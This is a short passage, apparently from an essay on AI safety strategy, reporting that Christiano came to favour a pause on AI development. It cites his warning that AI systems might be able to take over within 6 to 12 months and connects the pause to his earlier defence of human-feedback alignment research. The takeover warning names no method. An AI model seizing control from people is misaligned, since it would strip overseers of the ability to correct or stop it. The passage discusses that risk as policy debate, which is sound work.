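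Christiano has come to favour a pause too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and said that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. This is compatible with his earlier defence of human-feedback research, in which he argued that withholding useful alignment methods was a poor way to gain a few days, and that time would become more valuable as the danger approached. A pause would slow capabilities research directly, and alignment researchers could keep working during it.
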